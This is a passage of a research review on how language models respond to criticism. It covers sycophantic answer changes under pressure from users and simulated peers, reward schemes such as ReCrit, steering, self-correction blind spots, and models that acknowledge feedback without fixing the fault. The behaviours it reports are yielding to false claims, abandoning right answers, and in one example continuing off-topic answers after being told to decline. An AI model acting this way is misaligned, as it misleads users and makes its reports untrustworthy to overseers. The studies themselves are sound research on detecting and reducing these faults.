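| Safety | Balanced | 70.3% | 14.0% | +56 points |

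Before training, the model accepted nearly every claim about knowledge, true or false. On safety questions, it was easier to persuade it to abandon a right answer than to adopt one. Balanced training raised accuracy after misleading persuasion from 4.2% to 76.5% across all safety questions, but only from 1.3% to 9.9% on knowledge questions.

The most likely reason for the contrast is what the model already knew. Before training, it answered 72% of the safety questions correctly but only 37% of the knowledge questions. Safe answers also tend to resemble one another, so a model can learn to recognise them from examples, whereas knowing a fact in law does not help with one in physics. Balanced training can teach a model to rely on what it knows when someone disagrees, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. Besides making the model harder to mislead on safety questions, the training raised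 its first-answer accuracy on them to 89%.

The last column of the table somewhat overstates selectivity, because true claims were always paired with wrong answers and false claims with right ones, and a model tends to be surer of its right answers. The test questions also came from the same two collections as the training questions, with the same types of argument, so the results don't show whether the skill transfers to other questions or types of argument.

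### Rewarding the right response to criticism

Reinforcement learning can address the problem more directly by making the reward depend on what happened to the first answer. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5 models this way on science questions. After the model's first answer, a randomly chosen message opposed it, supported it or neutrally asked the model to verify it. Xu and colleagues reason that a model given only opposing messages could learn to change its answer whenever it is criticised, and a model given only supportive ones could learn never to change. Because the messages are mixed at random, their tone doesn't indicate whether the first answer should change.

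| First answer, then second | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | +1 |
| Right, then right | +0.6 |
| Wrong, then wrong | −0.1 |
| Right, then wrong | −1 |

Once the first answer is on the page, repairing a wrong one gains 1.1 over leaving it, and spoiling a right one costs 1.6 compared with keeping it. On a question with two options, a model whose first answer has a probability *p* of being right should therefore switch only if

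1.1(1 − *p*) > 1.6*p*

which means that *p* must be below about 0.41. A reward for the final answer alone would set the threshold at 0.5. The reward thus favours keeping an answer in close cases, but a probability of 0.34 would still be low enough to justify a change.

The next table gives results for the 9-billion-parameter model, averaged over tests in chemistry, biology and earth science. The second and third columns show shares of all questions.

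| Training | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 2.7% | +0.1 points |
| Reward for the final answer | 3.9% | 3.7% | +0.2 points |
| Reward for the change, with all weights | 8.1% | 1.7% | +6.4 points |
| The same, with a separate model choosing the final answer | 13.5% | 4.6% | +9.0 points |

Rewarding the final answer made the model change more answers, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong, with almost no net benefit. Rewarding the change itself nearly tripled the share of questions that went from wrong to right and reduced the share that went from right to wrong. The model's judgement therefore improved, since a greater readiness to change answers would have increased both shares. Supervised fine-tuning tended to increase both, and in its strongest version the model corrected fewer answers than it made wrong.

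The last row accounts for the paper's main result, an increase from 45.4% to 55.6% in accuracy after feedback. This is weaker evidence about revision, because the separate model reads the question and the candidate answers and reasons briefly before choosing. The system therefore gets another chance to solve the problem, and the share of right answers it loses rises along with the share of wrong answers it corrects.

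The size of the penalty for staying wrong also matters. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 increased corrections from 3.5% to 5.1% of questions. At 0.4, corrections fell sharply and the model abandoned more right answers. A heavy penalty pushes the model to change answers even without good evidence that they are wrong.

ReCrit teaches a model to disregard the tone of a message and check its own work, but not to evaluate a critique, because none of the messages contains information about the problem. A model trained this way has had no practice with critics who point to a particular step and are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

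### Whether models follow the truth or the crowd

Many tests of sycophancy can't measure selectivity because they record only whether an answer changed. *FIGS* (2026) examined 40 replies that SycEval's method had flagged as sycophantic and found that 9 were valid corrections. A developer who trained a model to lower its score on such a test would train it to reject some good feedback.

SycoBench-600, by Sinha, avoids this by testing correct suggestions as well as pressure. Its 600 multiple-choice items come from 272 questions in eight subjects, at three levels of difficulty. The simulated user expresses doubt, appeals to authority or suggests a wrong answer, with three wordings of each. The seven assistants differed substantially in how well they withstood the pressure and how selectively they changed their answers.

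*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measured how a group's answers influence a model's. Four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters each answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, saw the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again. In the baseline condition, three peers chose the right answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one. In the other two conditions, all six agreed, either on the right answer or on a wrong one.

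When the peers were unanimously wrong, the share of right answers that became wrong rose from 15.6% to 62.9%, while unanimously right peers raised the share of wrong answers that became right from 32.7% to 51.5%. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. They suggest two possible reasons. The questions a model gets wrong are usually harder, and the peers' answers came without reasons, so they may have been enough to create doubt but not to explain the right answer.

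The baseline also exaggerates the asymmetry. The mixed group already favoured the right answer, with three votes for it and one for each of three others. This helped models keep right answers and correct wrong ones, so unanimous right peers had less to add. The rates under unanimous groups, 62.9% and 51.5%, are much closer together than the increases of 47 and 19 points. Mistral 7B showed the reverse pattern, with right peers adding 15.5 points to the correction rate and wrong peers adding 9.6 to the abandonment rate.

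A different comparison in the same experiment is a better test of selectivity, because it covers only questions that the models had first answered wrongly. The models switched to the peers' answer in 51.5% of cases when all the peers gave the right answer, and in 56.8% when all the peers gave the same wrong answer. On these questions, the models were no more likely to adopt the peers' answer when it was right. Job titles also swayed the models by similar amounts towards right and wrong answers. As the number of peers with a label such as "team leader" rose from one to five, the models moved towards the labelled peers' answer about 30 percentage points more often when it was right and 28 points more often when it was wrong.

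Following six unanimous peers can be reasonable, because their agreement is strong evidence if each is usually right and they work independently. The models also had no way to know that these peers were fictional. But a model that can work out an answer should need the peers less, and asking for reasoning did not produce that result. When Qu and colleagues told the models to think step by step in both rounds, the abandonment rate under unanimously wrong peers fell from 63.9% to 36.5%, but the models also accepted fewer right answers. A request to reflect after the second answer mostly returned the models to their first answers, lowering abandonment to 41.2% and reducing corrections under unanimously right peers from 52.7% to 33.4%.

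### Room to reply

These results suggest that models have a single tendency to change their answers, which training or instructions can strengthen or weaken but not direct at wrong answers. Lee argues that the results look this way partly because the tests cut models off before they finish thinking. Lee gave four small models multiple-choice questions and replied to every answer, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could then write a reply of limited length before giving a final answer. The table compares short and long limits for three of the models. ARC-Challenge is a school science test.

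| Model and test | Reply limit (tokens) | Correction rate | Abandonment rate | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 12.3% | 8.4% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 43.2% | 13.6% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 21.8% | 13.0% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 43.1% | 12.6% | +3.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 96 | 21.3% | 3.6% | −0.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 | 49.6% | 3.6% | +3.9 points |
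| OLMo 2 7B, MMLU | 256 | 27.3% | 16.9% | +1.2 points |
| OLMo 2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 33.7% | 19.7% | +2.2 points |

Short token limits had mainly hidden the models' corrections. With higher limits, the models corrected far more errors and abandoned only slightly more right answers, if any. The same challenge that lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MMLU at 96 tokens raised it by 5.7 points at 1,024.

However, the challenge itself may have caused few of these corrections. Lee took each first answer from the probabilities the model gave to the four letters, before it had written any reasoning. The long reply was therefore the model's first chance to work through the question, and it might have corrected as many errors if the user had only asked it to think. Lee did not include that control. The step-by-step experiment by Qu and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. Their models reasoned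 before the first answer as well, so the errors that remained were ones that some reasoning had not fixed, and the models became harder to correct.

Lee also looked inside the models for a common cause of correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts behaviour from a model's internal activity. Lee trained one to predict which answers the model would correct after the challenge, using only questions it had first answered wrongly. Lee then tested whether the same probe could predict which right answers the model would abandon. If a general tendency to change answers controls both behaviours, a probe that detects it in one group of questions should work in the other.

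Lee scored the probe by how often it ranked an abandoned answer above a kept one, where 0.5 is chance. With short replies, it scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model and the layer. Adding the probe to the model's confidence improved predictions for all three models when replies were short, but not when they were long. Lee recorded the internal activity before the model began its reply, so the recordings did not depend on the limit on reply length. The difference must come from what the models did while replying.

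With long replies, abandonment was still partly predictable for Qwen3-4B. A probe trained directly on right answers improved on confidence, raising the score from 0.797 to 0.841. Only the connection between abandonment and correction disappeared, which suggests that long replies do not simply make the outcome harder to predict in advance.

This bears on attempts to suppress sycophancy by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity as it writes. Lee found a pattern that reduced the rate at which Qwen3-4B abandoned right answers from 6.1% to zero, but it also reduced corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy did not change. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that its model agreed with false claims 93% of the time when the user wrote casually but only 5% of the time under neutral wording. Steering against agreement did more damage under neutral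 wording, where there was little sycophancy to remove. It cut the model's acceptance of correct statements about hard facts by 30% there, compared with 3% in the casual case.

Lee then tried steering the model to keep its answer only when a classifier judged it right. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when the steering was based on which answers were actually right. The classifier was fairly good, scoring 0.81 on the same scale, but it still misjudged too many answers. Keeping the right answers and changing the wrong ones requires a way to tell them apart, which steering does not provide.

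Most of the steering tests had the models answer without writing any reasoning, so they don't show how steering would affect a model that reasons before answering. The other experiments are narrow too. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, Lee compressed them to run on a laptop, and every question was multiple choice. Even with long replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had been at least 90% confident in, although the challenge gave no evidence against them.

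The challenge was also the same sentence every time, and it gave no reasons. A false critique that gives reasons is harder to handle, because the model has to find the flaw in the reasons as well as check its answer. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, bare repetition swayed seven small open models about as easily as arguments did. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did respond to arguments, but they did so for false corrections as well as true ones. Compared with repetition, arguments that cited evidence raised their acceptance of true corrections by 7.7 points and of false ones by 8.7 points.

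## Acknowledging feedback without acting on it

A model can accept a correct criticism and still leave the fault in place. To detect this, an evaluation has to record separately whether the model says it accepts the feedback, whether its output changes, and whether the change fixes the fault the feedback identified. When OLMo 2 apologized and then left its answers unchanged, it accepted the feedback without acting on it, but those answers were right. The harder cases are those where the feedback is right and the fault remains.

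*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that changed its answer without fixing the mistake. GPT-5.2 was playing an adviser on side jobs, with instructions to decline off-topic questions. When a user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, the model answered, and the feedback was that it should have declined. In all four revisions, it kept arguing that painting still matters and changed only the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to painting commissions. Gemini 3 Flash, given the same kind of feedback on the same task, added the refusal on its third attempt and passed on its fourth.

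### How wide the gap is

In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) measured acknowledgement and revision separately. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash ambiguous requests that a later message clarified. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether each reply acknowledged the correction and whether it revised the work. The published totals don't show how many replies acknowledged the correction without revising the work, but they do limit that number, and the last column gives the limits.

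| Task | Acknowledged | Revised | Acknowledged without revising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 93.5% | 86.4% | 7.1% to 13.6% |
| Planning | 96.4% | 93.3% | 3.1% to 6.7% |
| Writing | 84.0% | 94.3% | 0% to 5.7% |

By this measure, empty acknowledgement is uncommon, and on writing tasks the models often revised without saying so. But many of the revisions failed. In a related comparison, the models revised in 90.7% of conversations and succeeded in 43.2%. Some of those failures were unrelated to the correction, since the models succeeded only 54% to 62% of the time even when they had the whole request from the start. In other failures, the revision kept traces of the first interpretation, especially in code, where an early guess can shape the whole structure of a program. In a small follow-up test, Lin and colleagues told the models to discard their earlier assumptions and rebuild. Success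 rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the judge found no remaining traces.

Old requirements also remain in models' output after a user replaces them outright. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) examined tasks that ten models had handled correctly until the user revised the request. The replaced requirement appeared in 31% of the new errors. When the user had proposed a change and then rejected it, the rejected proposal appeared in 60% of the new errors. These counts include mentions in explanations and code comments, some of which may be harmless.

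Yen and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to compare 842 revisions with the feedback that prompted them. It judged that 44% met every request in the feedback, 34% met some, and 22% met none. Revisions that met every request could still fail because the model broke a requirement it had previously met. On programming tasks, Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted an identical program in 48% of its revisions, DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 6%, and Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did.

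Some of the shortfall comes from uninformative feedback. On one set of tasks that require specialist knowledge, critics who could see the marking criteria helped models repair 73.8% of the requirements they had initially failed. With critics who couldn't see the criteria, models repaired 36.8%, about the same as when they started again without any feedback (36.5%).

### Graders can miss a repair

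If a grader can't tell a real repair from a reply that only reads well, training on the grader's preferences won't reliably favour repairs. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested this by planting faults in good answers. One fault was a database command with its condition removed, so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. Models then revised the answers, some with feedback on the fault and some without.

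Feedback raised the share of planted faults that Gemini 3 Flash fixed from 86.3% to 95.6%, and the share that the much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed from 42.7% to 77.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged whether the version written with or without feedback was better, in cases where only the one written with feedback had fixed the fault. It chose the repaired answer in 80.9% of the pairs written by Qwen3-8B, but in only 54.6% of those written by Gemini 3 Flash. The judge could also call a tie, so the remaining 45.4% includes ties as well as wrong choices. Still, a developer who used these verdicts as training data would often fail to reward the repair, especially for the stronger model.

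### When the critic knows the answer

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tried to rule out bad feedback as an explanation for models' failure to correct their answers. Five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, attempted questions from nine sets, which covered competition mathematics, science, trivia and long multiplication, among other subjects. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a critique based on the attempt, the correct answer and, where one existed, the worked solution. A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the critique. The model then tried again, for up to ten attempts in all, and could see every earlier attempt and critique.

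The researchers compared the results with a target accuracy, the level a model would reach if it fully used all the feedback. Every model levelled off below the target, usually after two to four rounds of fast improvement. The best models finished 15 to 25 points short on the AIME 2024 problems and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The content of the critiques did matter. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with full critiques, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

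Another model, o4-mini, then categorized the problems that Claude 3.7 had failed to solve, and human checkers agreed with 96% of the labels in a sample. Depending on the test and the version of Claude, o4-mini labeled 62.8% to 100% of the remaining errors "feedback resistance", meaning that Claude had good feedback but didn't use it correctly. The 100% figure comes partly from the 30 AIME problems, so it describes a handful of errors.

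"Resistance" also includes cases where a model tries to follow a critique but can't. In one task, the models had to multiply ordinary-looking numbers using the rules of base 16, and none got above 20% after ten attempts. Both versions of Claude became nearly perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication. The most likely reason for the difference is that Claude could carry out the corrected steps in base 10 but not in base 16, although the critiques were also worse in base 16.

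A model can succeed on multiple-choice questions just by never repeating an option, so inability can't explain why the models often went back to the same one or two.

The researchers looked for a cause and ruled out most candidates. Models that gave their first answers a higher probability were no less likely to correct them. The familiarity of a question's subject, measured by visits to its Wikipedia page, made no difference, and neither did the number of steps in the solution. Different models got stuck on different questions, so the questions alone did not explain the failures. Making the choice of tokens more random with each round barely helped. Drawing 25 answers and discarding any that the model had already tried helped more, but the models still fell short of the target.

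These models are now well behind the best, but the experiment still shows that a correct critique may not be enough to produce a correct revision, even when the model accepts the critique. Part of the problem is that the models repeat themselves.

### When the model writes its own critique

The same gap appears when a model criticizes its own work. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each new question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy a published item. The models invented the questions in half the sessions and looked for existing trick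 questions from outside the test in the other half.

Three models graded the questions, and a question failed if any of them objected. The model that had submitted it then explained what had gone wrong, wrote itself advice and tried again. The share of acceptable questions rose from 23% to 44%. But of the 567 second attempts that failed, 85.4% failed in the same way as the first. In one case, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads after wrongly reasoning that it was not part of the test. It submitted the same riddle on its second attempt, with the same justification.

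The 85.4% figure counts only the retries that failed. Each failed question had four retries, about 788 in all, and roughly 61% of these repeated the original kind of failure. A few kinds of failure were also so common that 74.7% of the failed retries would have matched the original by chance. The excess over chance is real, but at about 11 points it is much less dramatic than the 85.4% figure.

The published averages imply that 27% of retries after reflection succeeded, against 23% of first attempts. When the models had to invent questions, 13% of retries and 17% of first attempts succeeded, so a retry was no better than a fresh start. When they had to find existing questions, the rates were 44% and 29%, which suggests that the models learned something from the failure. Asking for a replacement without written advice worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice. Only a full explanation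 of the failure did better, and for six of the eight models that advantage was too small to rule out chance. The marking was also uncertain, since human graders agreed only moderately with the models' verdicts.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, studied the checks that reasoning models carry out unprompted. They sorted 277,534 steps of mathematical reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 into 17 categories, most of them with the help of another model. Nearly all of DeepSeek-R1's reflection went over earlier steps, and little of it examined why something had gone wrong or led to a change of approach.

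In one of the rare exceptions, DeepSeek-R1 reflected more fully. It detected that a triangle in its working had an area of 81, although the problem gave an area of 288 for part of that triangle. It concluded that the coordinates it had used were only for drawing the diagram, and started again without them.

After DeepSeek-R1 had stated an answer, its checks corrected only five wrong answers, all for formatting. QwQ, another reasoning model, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Kang and colleagues likewise found that such checks seldom correct an answer.

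Chen, Wu and colleagues then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut the reasoning off just after that answer and told the model, with examples, to look for the cause of the failure, consider what would have happened had it chosen differently, and adjust its strategy. The models then reached the right answer in 43 cases (69%), so they evidently had the knowledge to solve most of these problems. But the researchers did not report how many the models would have solved by starting again from the same point without these instructions. And because every case began with a wrong answer, the experiment can't show whether deeper reflection would also have turned right answers into wrong ones. The researchers found that MiniMax-M2, a newer model, monitored its own work more effectively.

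### Complete feedback and eight revisions

In all of these experiments, the critique could still be to blame. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ruled out that explanation in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* by using requirements that a simple program can check. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, using the same rules that determined whether the draft passed.

Nineteen models attempted three kinds of task, with 480 cases each. In the first, a text had to have an exact number of words and keep certain words or phrases. The feedback gave the current count, the target, the number of words to add or remove, and any missing phrases. In the second, given words had to appear in the text, often at fixed positions or at the ends of sentences. The third set the number of sentences and either banned certain words or limited the length of each sentence. Each model wrote a draft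 and could revise it up to eight times to satisfy every requirement at once. The table shows success rates for a selection of the models.

| Model | Exact length | Required words | Sentence rules | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
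| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.1% | 42.9% | 86.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both of which already have successors, succeeded about 99% of the time or more on every kind of task. The strongest models tested therefore now almost always act on feedback about requirements that a program can check.

Even these models needed several rounds to reach an exact length. The next table shows the share of cases solved by each point.

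| Model | First draft | 1 revision | 2 revisions | 4 revisions | 8 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 32.4% | 63.0% | 96.0% | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 42.4% | 71.8% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 12.5% | 25.8% | 56.5% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3% | 5.2% | 9.4% | 14.0% | 15.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's first revision fixed 29% of its faulty drafts, although the feedback specified exactly how many words to add or remove. Its final score is still too high to be luck, because nine independent drafts, each with a 5.2% chance of success, would succeed at least once in at most 38% of cases. The same calculation gives Qwen3 14B up to 19%, more than the 15.6% it achieved, so its results are no evidence that it used the feedback.

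When the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B and three models of similar size the same drafts to revise, Llama's success rate was 42.5 to 77.1 points higher than the others', so the differences between models did not come from their first drafts.

### The change requested and the change made

Word counts let researchers compare the change that feedback requested with the change the model made. Jiang, Liu and colleagues asked models to lengthen or shorten fixed texts by between 1 and 50 words, and recorded the actual change after one revision. They drew a response curve for each of ten models from 24 texts and found much the same curve on 48 others, so each model responded consistently.

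Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the length unchanged when asked for anything from removing 10 words to adding 20. Qwen3 32B tended to cut too much and add too little. Gemma 2 9B came fairly close to the requested change in both directions, but it reached the exact length in only 29.6% of cases because being a few words off counts as failure.

To see what later training contributes, the researchers compared two base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The columns overlap because a model can move in the right direction but overshoot so far that it ends up further from the target than it started.

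| Model | Moved in the right direction | Ended further from the target | Length unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 30.7% | 51.2% | 46.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, further trained | 90.1% | 21.1% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 39.1% | 47.3% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, further trained | 47.4% | 14.2% | 49.8% |

Further training taught Llama to act on the request, but it mostly taught Qwen to avoid making things worse, often by leaving the length unchanged. A developer who measured only how often revisions made things worse would have concluded that both models had improved, and that Qwen had improved more.

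Model size mattered less than one might expect. The main Qwen3 models hit the exact length 1.5% of the time at 1.7 billion parameters and 30.0% at 32 billion, but their edits did not come steadily closer to the requested change as size increased. Llama 3.1 8B did far better than a Qwen3 model four times its size, and better than Llama 3.1 70B on two of the three kinds of task. The researchers turned off extended reasoning wherever they could in the models they ran themselves, so Qwen3 might do better in ordinary use.

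### Repeated drafts

Depending on the kind of task, 79% to 90% of the runs that never succeeded repeated an earlier draft character for character. Many ended with the same draft three times in a row. Models that had repeated themselves in the first four revisions were much less likely to succeed in the next four than those that had not, even when their drafts were equally close to the target. When the researchers continued 144 failed runs for up to 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded.

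A likely cause is that language models tend to copy text they can see. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that use tools by sending commands to other programs. When a command had failed and the models could see the error message, they repeated the command exactly in 19% of cases, though they had never chosen it before the failure. Most of the effect remained when a neutral message replaced the error, so it came mainly from the presence of the failed command. The models could sometimes use the error message, but their tendency to copy was much stronger.

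Copying earlier drafts is only part of the problem. Jiang, Liu and colleagues took runs in which Llama 3.1 8B or GLM-4 9B had begun to repeat drafts and removed everything except the task, the current draft and the latest feedback. The share of runs in which the next draft was new rose by 42 percentage points for Llama and 49 for GLM, but final success rose only from 10.8% to 21.7% and from 3.3% to 8.3%, respectively. With other models and tasks, removing the history sometimes made repetition worse. Evidently, getting a model to write something new is easier than getting it to write something correct. The AIME and GPQA results suggested the same, since models still fell short of their targets when old answers were discarded.

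### Why success here is accurate compliance

The program that checked these drafts was never wrong, and it gave no more feedback once a draft met every requirement. The best policy was therefore to always follow the feedback. A model can succeed without ever judging whether to cut words, though it must still judge which words it can cut without losing a required phrase.

Suppose the target is 120 words, a draft has exactly 120, and a faulty checker reports 127. A model that follows reports precisely will cut seven words and spoil the draft, while a model disposed to reconsider would count the words and keep it. Both would have received the same score in the experiment, which included no faulty reports. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 may well be able to catch such a mistake, but their results don't show whether they follow feedback selectively.

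Following instructions is often the right thing to do. If a user asks for 120 words, the model has no reason to dispute the choice. But a statement that an answer is wrong is a claim, and it may be false. The chemistry model in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* went wrong by treating such a claim as an order to change its answer. The count in the checker's report is also a claim, but it was always true in this experiment, so a model could treat the whole report as an order without losing anything.

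Failing to act on feedback doesn't show judgement either. Qwen3 8B left the length of a text unchanged in half of its revisions when the request was correct. It would probably do much the same when the request rested on a miscount, so in a test that used only false feedback it would appear to be resisting the error. Only a test with both true and false counts would show whether a model can tell them apart or just tends to leave the length unchanged.

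## Whether training adds the ability to correct or brings out one already there

Instruction training made Llama 3.1 8B far more likely to change a text's length in the requested direction. The training may have taught the model a new skill or led it to use one it already had. Training on revisions could also work in either way.

On one account, an untrained model can't find its errors or can't work out what should replace them, and revision training adds that ability. If so, rewording the prompt should not be enough to make an untrained model correct itself. The model should need many sound examples to learn, and it should improve most in the subjects those examples cover.

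The other account is that training brings out an ability the model already has. On this view, the model can repair the error in some circumstances, but something about ordinary use keeps it from doing so, and training removes this obstacle. If so, presenting the error differently should be enough to produce a correction. A few training examples should help a lot, even if they come from another subject or end in wrong answers. But training should not help with errors that the model can't repair however they are presented.

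Both accounts can be true of the same model. It might need only a prompt to fix an arithmetic error but be unable to repair a flawed proof.

### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models can already repair errors that they leave in their own text. In one example, the user asks for the sum of 1 and 1 and adds that the answer is 3, and the model objects. In the other version, Tsui writes "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's own reply and lets the model continue. The model ends its reply there. The full test has 2,047 problems, which range from trivial questions to mathematics solutions containing real mistakes by language models. Tsui calls the difference between the two conditions the blind spot:

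blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model has a blind spot of 75% if it recovers from 80% of errors when they are in the user's message but only 20% of the same errors when they are in its own reply. Fourteen open models that don't write long reasoning before they answer had an average blind spot of 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

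Missing knowledge can't explain this gap, because the models corrected the same errors when they appeared in a user's message. But a user's message calls for a reply, while a model that has just stated an answer can stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where a new turn begins.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of the errors in its own reply, and adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%. With reasoning on, it recovered from 84.3% without the added word. One word could hardly have this effect if the model could not already repair these errors.

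However, Tsui supplied the word "Wait", and only after errors. The cue therefore indicated an error, as would a request to check that came only after wrong answers. A model that discarded whatever came before "Wait" and started again would have scored well. The test included no right answers, so it can't show how many the cue would have made the model abandon. It also doesn't show that a model would write "Wait" unprompted, or do so more often after an error than after a correct step.

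The evidence is also much weaker for mistakes that the models make themselves. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of their own errors that the models could have caught. The models may lack the knowledge to fix the rest, and the benchmark provides no evidence of a hidden ability to correct those. Wu and colleagues likewise found that models handled planted errors much more easily than natural ones.

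### Why a model might overlook its own errors

Tsui's explanation is that fine-tuning demonstrations rarely contain errors and repairs, because people usually delete a mistake before anyone else sees it and human judges prefer polished answers. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model that makes a mistake and recovers can still earn the full reward, so training can reinforce the recovery.

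To support this, Tsui counted words such as "wait", "but" and "hold on" in training data. The median example in several ordinary fine-tuning sets contained none. The medians were 30 and 170 in two sets written by reasoning models. These counts exaggerate the contrast, because reasoning examples tend to be much longer and "but" doesn't always introduce a correction.

A training experiment gives better evidence. Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 short examples from one of the reasoning sets. The table compares Tsui's version with DeepSeek's version of the same model, which learned from 600,000 reasoning examples. The last four columns show how often each version reached the right answer.

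| Problems | Blind spot before | 5,306 examples: user's error | 5,306 examples: error in own reply | 600,000 examples: user's error | 600,000 examples: error in own reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 82.9% | 67.8% | 61.9% | 90.6% | 46.2% |
| School mathematics | 97.1% | 55.6% | 36.3% | 69.2% | 59.9% |
| Mathematics with real model errors | 88.9% | 29.5% | 23.2% | 49.1% | 48.9% |

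The small training set reduced the blind spot by 76.0% on average. The model got better at fixing its own errors, so the reduction wasn't just due to it getting worse at fixing the user's. In school mathematics, the original model had a blind spot of 97.1%, so it can have recovered from at most 2.9% of its own errors, while the fine-tuned model recovered from 36.3%. More than 98% of the training examples were not about mathematics. If training brings out an existing ability, one would expect a few examples in other subjects to have a large effect.

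The larger training set also raised accuracy on the user's errors, by 14 to 23 points compared with the small set. A model's tendency to overlook its own mistakes can't explain that difference, so the longer training probably added some ability, though it may be the ability to solve the problem from scratch rather than to correct a mistake.

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical cause instead. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state, *h*, and ask whether it grows as the model writes. The matrix *J*ₜ = ∂*h*ₜ/∂*h*ₜ₋₁ describes how a disturbance changes in one step, and the product of these matrices describes its change over the whole text. Let *ρ* be the largest absolute eigenvalue of that product, which indicates whether repeated application would make a disturbance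 grow or shrink. According to Petrova and Vejsiu, the blind spot exists exactly when *ρ* ≥ 1, and a cue of strength *κ*, between 0 and 1, restores correction exactly when

*κ* > (1 − *ρ*) / (1 + *ρ*)

These two claims are hard to reconcile. Whenever *ρ* is at least 1, the right-hand side is zero or negative (at *ρ* = 1.5 it is −0.2), so any cue with any effect should work. This doesn't explain why "But" worked less well than "Wait" in Tsui's experiment. The proof also derives that *κ* must be below this threshold, then concludes that it must be above it.

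The theory also assumes that a user's error enters as text while the model's own error enters as a disturbance in its internal state. Tsui's experiment presented both errors as the same text. Petrova and Vejsiu report that their predictions closely match measured blind spots, but their argument still depends on an assumption that the experiment doesn't meet.

### Moving the error to another part of the conversation

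The software that runs a chat model labels each part of a conversation as coming from the user, the model, a tool or the system. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested how these labels affect correction. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and kept the cases where the model continued without pointing out the error. They then asked the model to check its reasoning, either immediately or after they had repeated the claim word for word under a different label. The table shows how often the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong, with 30 problems in each row.

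| Model and task | Own reasoning only | Repeated as a user message | Repeated as a calculator result | Repeated as a memory note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, arithmetic | 0.0% | 60.0% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, logic | 0.0% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
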